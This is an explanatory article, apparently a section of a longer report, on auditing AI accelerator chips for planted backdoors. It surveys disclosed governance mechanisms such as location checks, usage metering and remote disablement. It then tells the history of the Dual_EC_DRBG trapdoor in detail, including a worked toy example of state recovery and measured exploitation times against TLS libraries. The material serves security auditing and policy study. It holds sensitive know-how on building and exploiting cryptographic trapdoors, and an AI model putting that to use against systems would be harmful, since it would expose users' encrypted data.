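# Can AI chips be checked for planted backdoors? Dual_EC, rigged random number generators and the audit of accelerator firmware

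## What would count as a backdoor in an AI chip, and who needs to check for one?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and the policy literature usually uses NVIDIA's H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, as its example. Most of those transistors do arithmetic or hold data. A small share form small, ordinary processors that start the chip, set its clock speed, monitor its temperature and manage its memory. The software these processors run is the chip's firmware. The maker writes it, it runs beneath the operating system, and the customer normally gets it as a compiled binary, without human-readable source code.

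An accelerator normally has no internet connection of its own. It sits in a host server, whose general-purpose processor feeds it work and whose network card carries traffic in and out of the building. Data and commands passing between the chip and a distant party ordinarily have to cross equipment that the server's owner controls.

A backdoor is a deliberately planted function or weakness that gives someone access or control the user does not know about. In an accelerator, the two concerns are covert reporting, which sends out information about the chip, its location or its work, and covert control, which lets someone else slow, stop or alter the chip. These concerns are old in computing, but AI chips complicate them because governments are now asking for disclosed versions of the same functions.

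### The functions that governments want

The usual name for a disclosed function of this sort is a hardware-enabled mechanism: something built into AI hardware or its firmware to serve a governance or security aim. The idea is less exotic than it sounds. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to the iPhone, where such a mechanism keeps unauthorised applications off the device, and to Google, which uses one to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. For AI accelerators the main proposals are these:

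- Location verification: a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal outruns light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away.
- Usage measurement: counters on the chip record how much computation it has done.
- Operating licences: the chip needs a cryptographic permit, renewed from time to time, to run at full speed.
- Remote disablement: an outside party withholds the permit, or sends a command, and the chip slows down or stops.

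These are at very different stages. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and rated timed location checks in software as near-term, while tamper-resistant metering and built-in off-switches still need research. Some of the hardware for metering already exists. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power draw, though its designers meant them for debugging. One licensing proposal that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, similar to how Intel already sells processor features that customers pay to unlock. The most recent assessment of location checks, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed pings backed by physical inspections. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings and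 recommends that a certified third party run the servers.

Advocates say that none of this requires secrecy. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that users could make verifiable claims about their own chips without anyone monitoring them in secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also favours the idea, but warns that a careless implementation could give governments a new means of surveillance.

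Declared mechanisms make undeclared ones harder to find. A location check needs an identity key on the chip, firmware that answers a remote party, and a permitted path through the owner's network. A covert reporting function would need much the same parts, so finding them doesn't show that one exists if the chip already has a declared location check.

### Keys, signatures and seeds

All of these mechanisms rest on cryptography, and so do most ways of checking them, so a few terms are worth having early.

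A digital signature is a number computed from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Chipmakers sign their firmware. According to Ansari, the H100's start-up process relies on keys fused into the chip at manufacture and refuses firmware without a valid signature. A chip's root of trust is the part that checks everything loaded after it and that nothing else on the chip checks. Attestation builds on the root of trust. The chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it has loaded, and a remote party verifies the signature.

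Firmware integrity checks can establish that a chip is running the maker's unaltered firmware. They can't show whether the maker put a backdoor in that firmware, which is what matters to a buyer who distrusts the maker. Reading the source code would not settle this unless the buyer could also show that the firmware binary was built from that code. That requires a reproducible build, a process that lets anyone turn the same source into an identical file.

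Secret keys come from a random number generator, the component that produces unpredictable numbers. If an outsider can predict its output, the keys made from it are no longer secret. Chip governance proposals can use these generators too. One off-switch design that Ansari reviews would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each with its own generator of about 70 transistors, so that every licence request is different.

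Cryptographers use the word "seed" for two different things. An entropy seed is the secret, unpredictable starting value that a generator stretches into a long stream of numbers. A derivation seed is a published value from which the writers of a standard compute its fixed constants, so that others can repeat the computation and see that nobody picked the constants for a hidden purpose. One reason for this precaution is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator in an official American standard, whose constants could have let whoever chose them predict its output.

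### Four things that go by one name

People who argue about backdoors in chips often mean different things by the word. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, noted that no technical definition of it had ever been widely accepted, and the debate over AI chips has not made its meaning clearer. The word covers at least four things that need to be kept separate.

| | Did the maker intend it? | What does the buyer know? | What might it look like on an accelerator? |
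|---|---|---|---|
| Declared mechanism | Yes | That it exists and what it is for | A location check described in the sales contract |
| Declared mechanism with an undisclosed extra use | Yes | That it exists, but only part of its purpose | A location check whose replies also carry details of the chip's workload |
| Covert function | Yes | Nothing | Firmware that slows the chip on a command missing from every manual |
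| Accidental flaw | No | Nothing | A programming error that lets an outsider take over the firmware |

Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* (2018) gives the most careful definition of a backdoor as an intentional construct, known to whoever built the system and unknown to its user, that undermines the security the user expects. To make this precise, they compare the system as the developer understands it, as the user understands it, and as it actually is. Ordinary privileged access, such as an administrator's login, appears in all three. A backdoor appears in the developer's understanding and in the actual system, but not in the user's understanding. An accidental flaw appears only in the actual system.

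A declared mechanism with an undisclosed extra use fits this scheme badly, because the user knows about the function but not everything it does. Zdziarski's test handles the case better because it covers consent as well as intent and access, and a buyer who agreed to report a chip's location has not agreed to report its workload. This may be the hardest of the four to check in practice. A search for undocumented code will miss it because the code is documented, and the extra use may lie partly in what the recipient does with the data, which no examination of the chip can reveal.

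Sources also disagree about whether a publicly disclosed mechanism can be a backdoor. The Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s, openly gave the government a way to read users' data, and both CNAS and NVIDIA call it a back door. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA bases the distinction on user control, saying that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", whereas a hard-wired kill switch is a permanent flaw. By Thomas and Francillon's definition, an off-switch that every customer knows about is not a backdoor. This narrower definition is the useful one for checking chips, because nobody has to open a chip to find a disclosed off-switch. Whether such a switch is good policy is a question for legislatures.

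### Why code rarely settles intent

Three of the four categories depend on the maker's intent, which the evidence often doesn't show. Thomas and Francillon break a backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state that the payload leads to. When an explicit instruction takes the program from trigger to payload, the intent is obvious. They cite a D-Link router that skipped its password check for any browser that identified itself with one particular string of characters.

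Suppose instead that a program copies a password into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. An overlong password spills into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can use the spill to take control. Programmers have often made this error by accident, and one who made it on purpose would write the same code. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor and conclude that nobody can tell it from an accident on technical grounds alone.

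The remaining evidence is circumstantial. An investigator with the project's change history can find out who inserted the code and when, which is how an attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003 was exposed. With only binaries, the investigator can compare successive versions and ask whether a change had a legitimate reason. A fragment that only raises someone's privileges, and that never runs in normal operation, is grounds for suspecting its author. Thomas and Francillon concede that these methods rely on human judgement and don't amount to proof.

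All eleven real backdoors in their main comparison were blatant rather than deniable. But people found these backdoors mostly by laborious manual analysis, and crude ones are easier to find, so the sample is very weak evidence of how many subtle ones exist. The buyer of an accelerator is also worse placed than someone investigating Linux, because the firmware normally arrives without its change history.

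Whether a flaw was planted hardly matters to someone whose only aim is to protect a data centre, because a flaw that lets an outsider stop the chips needs fixing either way. It matters a great deal for accusations. A maker confronted with a deniable backdoor can call it a bug, apologise and issue a patch, just as an honest maker would with a real bug.

### Who needs to know

The most familiar checker is a buyer who distrusts the seller's government. China's Cyberspace Administration was in this position when it summoned NVIDIA over possible backdoors in the H20 processor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. NVIDIA denied that there were any. Such a buyer fears covert reporting in peacetime and covert control in a crisis. It has as many chips as it can afford, and may run them under any conditions or cut them open, but it normally lacks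 the firmware's source code and the circuit design. The circuit design matters because a hidden function could be a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to the circuits during design or manufacture, rather than part of the firmware.

A regulator has nearly the opposite problem. If a law orders chipmakers to include a location check, the regulator must know that the mechanism does what the law says and nothing more. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered in June 2026 for the House defence bill, would have the Secretary of Commerce require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism that reveals illegal diversion. It adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding one, and it leaves open how anyone would confirm that a given location check has no off-switch attached. The regulator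 does have legal power over the designer, since under the same amendment the Secretary could demand essential information about the mechanisms. But it mostly lacks access to the chips, which are in other people's buildings abroad.

(One trap in the vocabulary: the "attestations" in this legislation are statements by companies that their chips are accounted for. As Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) sets out, they are an alternative to inspections and location pings. They have nothing to do with the signed statements that a chip produces.)

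Two states that have agreed to limit some use of AI, and want their chips to prove compliance, would also need to check for backdoors. If a company in one state designed the chips and the other state has them in its data centres, the designer's state fears that its rival has tampered with the hardware to make it report falsely, while the rival fears that the chips arrived with a backdoor already in them. Neither can rely on its own experts' inspection and expect the other to accept the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a separate monitoring processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Its condition for trust on all sides is that the devices be fully open source, open to audit, and able to withstand tampering by a state. Ansari would settle for hardware that reliably shows when someone has interfered with it, on the model of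 nuclear inspections. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

These parties want conflicting things. Most writing on chip governance treats the chip's owner as the adversary, a word *Secure, Governable Chips* uses for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism. That is why there is interest in sealed enclosures, some of which would wipe their secrets or permanently disable the chip on detecting an intrusion. But a buyer looking for backdoors suspects the maker, and an enclosure that keeps the owner from altering the mechanism also keeps the owner from inspecting it. Publishing the design helps, but someone still has to show that the installed chip matches it.

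Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. A single hidden function would therefore refute NVIDIA's denial, but no number of uneventful tests could prove it. A checker can still rule out particular functions in particular places, given assumptions that the other side may or may not accept. Some kinds of evidence rule out far more than others. What evidence could justify the statement "this chip contains no undeclared reporting or control function"?

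## How did the Dual_EC backdoor work, and how was it exposed?

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) has a fuller public record than almost any other suspected backdoor. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, supplied it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put it into an official standard in 2006 and dropped it in 2014. NIST writes cryptographic standards for the civilian side of the US government, and in practice much of the world uses them too. In 2007 two outsiders showed, using only the published standard, that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a key to it. Documents suggesting that the backdoor was intentional came out in 2013, though nobody has ever published the key.

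### Two fixed points on a curve

A random number generator of this type holds a secret number, its state, which it first computes from an entropy seed. Each time a program requests random numbers, the generator computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become secret keys, but others are sent unencrypted, because two computers setting up an encrypted connection begin by exchanging random values that an eavesdropper can read. This is safe as long as nobody can work out the state from an output, but anyone who learns the state can compute the numbers that follow.

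Dual_EC does this with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Adding two points means drawing the line through them, finding where it meets the curve a third time, and flipping the sign of y there. Adding up s copies of a point Q gives the multiple sQ. A computer can calculate sQ from s in a fraction of a second, even when s has 77 digits. Recovering s from sQ is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way to solve it at that size on a well-chosen curve.

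The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Writing x(...) for the x-coordinate of a point, and s(i) for the state at step i, the generator works like this:

- Next state: s(i+1) = x(s(i)P)
- Output: x(s(i)Q), with the top 16 bits removed

In the version that uses a standard curve called P-256 (the name has nothing to do with the point P), the state is a 256-bit number and each block of output has 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

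Each step is one-way by itself, so someone who sees x(sQ) or x(sP) can't find s. The backdoor is possible because both steps use the same s.

### What the trapdoor does

Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. This person sees an output, works out the point R = sQ that it came from, and multiplies that point by d:

dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper never learns s and doesn't need it. The secret number d is called a trapdoor because it makes a hard problem easy for whoever holds it.

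The whole thing fits on a toy curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, if we leave out the removal of bits. Take Q = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The next nine multiples have the same x-coordinates in reverse order, with the sign of y flipped. 19Q is the curve's version of zero, so the cycle then restarts and 20Q equals Q. The designer picks d = 5, keeps d secret, and publishes Q = (5, 1) and P = 5Q = (9, 16).

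Suppose the generator is in state 4. It outputs x(4Q) = 3. Its next state is x(4P), which is 5 because 4P = 20Q = Q.

An observer who knows d sees only the output, 3. Putting x = 3 into the equation gives y² = 27 + 6 + 2 = 35, which leaves 1 modulo 17, so y is 1 or 16. The observer multiplies the point (3, 1) by d, which is 5, and gets (5, 1). Choosing y = 16 would give (5, 16), which has the same x-coordinate. That x-coordinate, 5, is the generator's new state, so its next output will be x(5Q) = 9. The observer can continue predicting outputs indefinitely. The following state is x(5P) = 16, and the output after that is x(16Q) = 10.

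The real generator drops 16 bits of each x-coordinate, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. Shumow and Ferguson described how an eavesdropper could search them in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the slides of the 2007 talk that made the problem famous. About half the values correspond to no point on the curve, so roughly 32,000 candidates for the next state remain. The eavesdropper uses each candidate to compute the next few bytes of output and discards those that don't match the actual output. To test the method, Shumow and Ferguson replaced the standard's Q with one whose trapdoor they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output (one block and two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state.

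### Why nobody else can find the key

In the toy, anyone can find d by reading along the table until P turns up in fifth place. On P-256 the table would have about 2^256 entries. The best published general methods avoid writing it all out but still need around 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could carry out. A designer gets d without solving anything, by choosing it first and computing P from it. (Choosing P first and computing Q as a secret multiple of it works equally well, since either number gives the other with a short calculation.)

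The number of points on P-256 is prime, so for any two of its points there is some d that links them, however they were chosen. In *Dual EC*, the most detailed history of the affair, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) compare d to a skeleton key that is mathematically guaranteed to exist. An honest designer who drew P and Q at random wouldn't know d, but a dishonest one would. The points look the same in both cases, so no test of the generator, however long, can distinguish them. A checker needs evidence of how the designer chose the points, and the standard had none.

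### Drafting, 1998 to 2006

The standards work began around 1998 in a committee of X9, the American banking-standards body, which works under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, later gave two talks on what went wrong. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, he recalled that the committee made very little progress until it became mainly a US government effort, with NIST and the NSA doing most of the writing. Green's *From Heartbleed to Juniper and Beyond* also dates the NSA's development of Dual_EC to 1998, with a question mark. Adam Young and Moti Yung had already published work in 1996 on cryptographic systems that leak their secrets only to their designer, and Green presents Dual_EC as essentially one of their constructions moved onto an elliptic curve, with some bits cut off.

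The generator spread from X9 to two other standards bodies. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well into drafting its own standard for random numbers, which didn't include Dual_EC. The US delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing Dual_EC in 2005. NIST was writing its own version, Special Publication 800-90, in parallel with the X9 text.

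In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) argue that the NSA deliberately started with ANSI and ISO rather than NIST, and so avoided early public scrutiny. Academic cryptographers do much of the vetting of NIST proposals, but ANSI's membership fees keep most universities out and ISO admits only national standards bodies. Kelsey's account is also compatible with an unplanned order, since the X9 work began years before anyone at NIST moved it to a more open venue. Either way, few independent experts saw the design before it was nearly settled.

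NIST held a public workshop in July 2004. NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the company Entrust presented Dual_EC. The generator was obviously slow, and Bernstein and colleagues estimate that it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Johnson justified the slowness in his slides by promising "increased assurance", arguing that the generator's security rested on a famous hard problem in number theory.

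That October Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. This meant that somebody had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it, and that number is the trapdoor. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in the same kind of way as a curve's standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't caught the significance at the time. He had depended heavily on the agency during the drafting. In a passage of his working notes on this family of generators, he marked where his own competence ended and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys".

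In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian elliptic-curve cryptography company, filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor in full. It covered using the trapdoor to give law enforcement access, and ways of choosing the points so that nobody could have a trapdoor. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense that spring to see whether the government wanted it kept secret. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from this that the NSA knew about the trapdoor by April 2005. The Department recommended against secrecy, and the application went online on 27 July 2006.

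A patent filing that fully explained the trapdoor was in a public database for 13 months before the Microsoft talk, but cryptographers in general didn't notice it until December 2013. Brown later wrote that he had tried to disclose the possibility quietly, through the patent and a remark in a 2006 paper, and had expected the later publicity to make the standards bodies withdraw the points.

According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the problem to the ANSI committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way", that existing devices already used them and needed official certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. According to Kelsey's slides, the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. He now says the obvious remedy was to generate new points in a way anyone could verify and make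 them the default. The committee instead added an appendix explaining how implementers could generate their own points.

The appendix gave implementers less freedom than it seemed to. NIST recommended against using points other than the NSA's, and its rules for laboratory certification allowed only the NSA's. A company that chose the safer course of using different points therefore could not get its product certified. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever used different points.

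Kostyuk and Landau find that NIST's staff asked the wrong question. The staff asked whether someone *had* corrupted the algorithm, and found no evidence of it, when they should have asked whether someone *could* have. The published equations alone were enough to show that this was possible.

### A small bias and a late repair

The first public criticism was that the output was not quite random, and it did not concern the trapdoor. NIST published a draft in December 2005 and gave the public until 1 February 2006 to comment. In March, the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that an algorithm could predict the next bit slightly better than chance, with an advantage of 0.0011.

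Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, improved on this in May. On average, 65,536 points on the curve share each possible 240-bit ending. But endings shared by more points come up more often in the generator's output, so the average across real output blocks should be slightly higher. The researchers measured 1.32 million blocks and got 65,537. Using this difference, a test given 4,000 blocks could tell Dual_EC from true randomness about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Analysing each set of 4,000 blocks took two and a half hours on an ordinary computer.

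The flaw would not have let anyone steal a key, and Gjøsteen called its practical impact modest. He still thought it unacceptable, because the only argument for using such a slow generator was its mathematical foundation. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko made the same point, noting that NIST had offered an informal discussion but no proof that breaking the generator would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem.

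The bias and the trapdoor both exist because the generator discards too few bits. Bernstein and colleagues point out that if NIST had responded to the criticism by discarding far more, it would have closed the trapdoor without knowing it was there. Each extra bit discarded doubles the number of values an eavesdropper has to try. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko even represented the trapdoor number by a different letter and remarked that it was difficult to determine, which was true for everyone except possibly the person who had chosen the points.

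NIST adopted the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias. Both papers came after the February deadline for comments, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST had acted on other late comments.

Nine months later, in March 2007, NIST changed the algorithm. The 2006 version let a program mix extra data, such as the time of day, into the state at the start of each request. This happened to break the trapdoor in many cases. Someone who holds d and sees x(sQ) can compute x(sP), but the generator had mixed the extra data into s before computing its next state, so that state was no longer x(sP). The 2007 version adds an ordinary update at the end of each request, before any new data goes in. The state is then x(sP), and the holder of d only has to guess what the program mixes in next.

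The official reason for the change was to protect the latest output from someone who steals the state. Bernstein and colleagues object that a simpler and faster change would have done this better. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), a page on a research website that they help to run, suggests that NIST added the mixing feature for consistency with its other generators, unaware of any trapdoor, and that the NSA then persuaded NIST to repair the damage to the trapdoor. This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it, and a clumsy engineering decision would have produced the same text.

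### The talk in Santa Barbara

Shumow and Ferguson presented their result in August 2007, at an evening session of short informal talks during the annual Crypto conference. Their argument used only public information. The standard gives the points P and Q but not how Q was derived. A number linking the two points must exist, and anyone who knows it can predict the generator's output. Shumow and Ferguson stressed that they were not accusing NIST of having planted a backdoor, and said they didn't know whether the designer had the number. To fix the weakness, they suggested either cutting off about half the bits of each x-coordinate or generating a new random Q for every copy of the generator.

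Brown and Gjøsteen identified the same weakness in a formal paper at the same conference, *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90*. They set out to supply the missing security proof, and showed that the points the generator computes are indistinguishable from random ones, provided that two problems about elliptic curves are as hard as they appear. The proof also requires Q to be random. They explained that this requirement matters for security because an adversary who knows a d with dQ = P can recover the secret state from the output. The best available argument for the generator's security therefore depended on Q being random, which nobody outside the NSA could check.

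In November the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the story to a wider public in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Schneier, 2007). He told readers not to use the generator under any circumstances, but he was puzzled about the motive. He thought it made no sense as a trapdoor, because it was public and rather obvious, or as engineering, because it was too slow for anyone to want. The same day, Finney (2007) retraced the reasoning from the published text in *Possible backdoor in FIPS SP 800-90 PRNG*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, and asked NIST either to publish the seeds used to generate its points or to revise the points.

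NIST did neither. It told Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and that it was therefore not withdrawing the algorithm. This repeated the drafting committee's mistake. Such evidence could hardly exist without a confession or a leak, because someone who holds d and uses it only to eavesdrop leaves no trace in the generator.

Most cryptographers considered the matter closed. They assumed that nobody would choose a generator that was slow, biased and now notorious.

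### The Snowden reports and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian* reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In them the NSA described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence commercial cryptography standards. The *Times* didn't name Dual_EC until several days later, but its first report described a 2006 NIST standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007, which left little doubt about which algorithm it meant. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In one memo the agency called its effort to get the standard accepted "a challenge in finesse".

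Bernstein and colleagues were most surprised that the generator was still in use. Dozens of certified software libraries offered it, and it was the default in one from RSA Security, which the NSA had paid $10 million, according to Reuters. Juniper Networks had also built it into its firewalls.

Within five days, NIST reopened the standard for comment, and by the end of the month it had strongly advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC. On 21 April 2014 it announced the generator's removal and issued a draft revision without it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* dates the final revision to 24 June 2015. In a January talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) conceded that NIST had known about both the bias and the possible backdoor while drafting the standard and had failed to deal properly with either. He called the episode a disaster, and NIST later changed how it writes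 standards.

### Did the NSA hold the key?

Some of this is beyond dispute. Anyone can check the trapdoor's algebra with the toy example. Kelsey confirms that the NSA supplied the generator and the points, and the standard never explained where the points came from. Outsiders knew all this in outline by the end of 2007. None of the published drafting documents named the NSA as the source, but that November Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* openly treated the generator as the agency's contribution.

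It is an inference that the NSA held d, and writers differ in how firmly they state it. Kostyuk and Landau state as fact that the agency built a backdoor. Bernstein and colleagues write that the available documents and news stories strongly suggest it. Kelsey, still working for the government, says the NSA "is alleged" to have done it. Project Bullrun's website leaves open whether Dual_EC's creators gave it a backdoor.

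The inference is strong. The memos come closest to direct evidence, though the *Times* used the cautious word "appear" to describe them. The 2004 email is stronger evidence than it might seem, because it predates the controversy and comes from an insider with no reason to invent it. Johnson described Q as the product of a secret number and reported that the NSA had forbidden public discussion of the alternative. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that ban. The certification rule and the 2007 change also fit the inference, as does a 2008 proposal, co-written by an NSA employee, to make encrypted web connections send more random data in the open. The proposal's stated purpose made little sense to Bernstein and colleagues, and its effect was to make Dual_EC much easier to exploit. Each of these has a possible innocent explanation, but all of those explanations would have to be true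 at once.

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive side from 2003 to 2011, told a security conference in May 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual_EC for its own use. He said he had expected nobody else to use it, because it was ugly and slow, and that others were free to put in their own parameters. The NSA may well have wanted it for itself, since an agency that alone holds d can use the generator safely. But his account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA Security, meant to make Dual_EC the default for RSA's customers, and with a certification rule that shut out everybody else's parameters. George also said that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and carry out the attack in practice, and that none had. A team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had done both in a paper posted the month before.

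The other statement came from Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research. In a letter in the February 2015 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, he expressed regret that the agency had kept supporting Dual_EC after researchers found in 2007 that a trapdoor was possible. He left open whether the NSA had planted one, though *Le Monde* wrongly reported the letter as an admission that it had.

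Baez, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), 30 signatories who were mostly mathematicians and cryptographers, replied in the June issue that he had tried hard to suggest there was no backdoor without ever directly denying it. They listed his omissions, including the payment, the suppressed discussion of how to generate the points, and the fact that the design made no mathematical sense except as a backdoor. Woit (2015), in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, argued that either the NSA chose the points innocently and for some reason won't say so publicly, or it planted a backdoor and was using the journal to mislead mathematicians.

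Woit treated the letter as the NSA's only official statement on the subject, but its official status turned out to be doubtful. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* reports that an agency spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that Wertheimer had retired in the autumn of 2014 and submitted the piece afterwards. The agency could therefore disown the letter, and no current official had to answer the question.

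The NSA could still settle most of this. If it published d, anyone could check in a fraction of a second whether multiplying Q by d gives P. If it had computed the points from a derivation seed, publishing the seed would largely clear it. But Johnson's email suggests that no such seed exists and that someone made Q by multiplying P by a secret number. If so, the only innocent explanation is that the NSA discarded the number, which it cannot prove.

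## What happened when Dual_EC went into real products?

A trapdoor in a standard is useful to an attacker only once products use that standard to generate keys. Project Bullrun puts the number of certified implementations of Dual_EC in the hundreds. Most offered it only as one of several approved generators. RSA Security and Juniper Networks relied on it more heavily, and an intruder later took over Juniper's version.

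### RSA's default

BSAFE was a set of cryptographic routines that RSA Security licensed to software makers. Its default random number generator was Dual_EC, so programmers who didn't choose another one used it, and the people who used their products had no way of knowing this.

Reuters (2013) learned of the $10 million deal from two people familiar with the contract and reported in December that the sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. Former employees said nobody raised an alarm because business leaders had handled the deal, and the laboratory that once shaped BSAFE was mostly gone. Several thought government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as a secure advance. RSA adopted Dual_EC before NIST approved it, and an official familiar with the proceedings said the NSA then cited early use inside the government as an argument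 for approval.

RSA (2013) replied two days later and categorically denied that it had entered a secret contract to build in a "known flawed random number generator". It said it had chosen Dual_EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always pick another generator. It also said it had never signed a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

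In its reply, RSA denied knowing of the flaw or meaning harm, but it did not deny a payment. Both denials could be true if the NSA paid RSA to use a generator that RSA believed was sound. In February 2014, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave a further reason for the default, saying it had helped the company meet government certification requirements. That may explain why RSA kept Dual_EC after 2006, but it is a poor explanation for why RSA chose it in 2004, two years before NIST's standard existed.

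After the warnings of 2007, RSA relied on NIST to assess them, and NIST left the standard unchanged. Princeton's CITP noted that RSA stopped shipping Dual_EC as the default only after NIST advised against it in September 2013. The published warnings had no effect on the product for six years because each organisation left the judgement to someone else.

### What it would have cost to use the key

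Shumow and Ferguson had tried the trapdoor on raw output. Real products send only some of their random numbers in the open, and in pieces, so it wasn't obvious that someone with the key could do much with it. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues measured this for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014).

At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends 28 random bytes and often a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, all unencrypted. Someone who holds the trapdoor number needs to see nearly all of a 30-byte block to work out the secret values behind the encryption keys.

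Like Shumow and Ferguson, the researchers used a Q whose trapdoor number they knew, and put it into copies of four widely used libraries. Three came only as compiled code, so the team had to find the constants, and the tables and self-test answers computed from them, in the binaries. They then recorded connections made with the altered libraries and recovered the encrypted contents. The times below are the longest each recovery could take on a cluster of 16 server processors.

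| Library | Detail that set the cost | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | The server sends 31 to 60 consecutive bytes of output | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Only 28 consecutive bytes are visible | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel | 28 bytes from an earlier connection, or a partly overwritten session identifier | 63 minutes or 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | A whole block is visible, but the library mixes in the time, a process number and a counter | About 1 second if only the exact time is unknown; 83 minutes if the process number is too |

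How hard Dual_EC was to exploit depended on implementation details that don't look like security decisions. BSAFE for C was the easiest target because it saved leftover random bytes for the next request, a common way to avoid waste that also put a long unbroken run of output on the network. The Java version didn't save them, so an attacker had to test about two billion candidates instead of about a million. OpenSSL's extra inputs included a counter, and each unknown bit of it doubled the work, which could make recovering the generator's state much harder. For the other libraries, one recovery typically used less than a dollar's worth of electricity. With some types of signature, an eavesdropper could also recover the server's long-term signing key from a single recorded connection and then impersonate the server.

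The Java library also contained code for the 2008 proposal to make connections send more random data, but a single fixed setting disabled it. When the researchers changed the setting, the server sent enough output for a quick recovery. They had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with the feature on.

These measurements show what a key-holder could have done, but how many connections were really exposed is much less clear. Only the BSAFE libraries used Dual_EC by default. An internet-wide scan got usable replies from 21.8 million servers and found 720 with the label that BSAFE's Java version adds to its connections. The scan couldn't count servers using the C version, which normally adds no label. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run the Windows library, but they would have used Dual_EC only if someone had selected it.

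### A certified generator that could not run

OpenSSL needed a repair before the team could test it because its Dual_EC code did not work. OpenSSL is a free cryptographic library that a large share of web servers use, and its separate module for government customers included Dual_EC. In December 2013 OpenSSL's project manager, Steve Marquess, announced that Checkoway and Green had found a bug that prevented all use of the generator.

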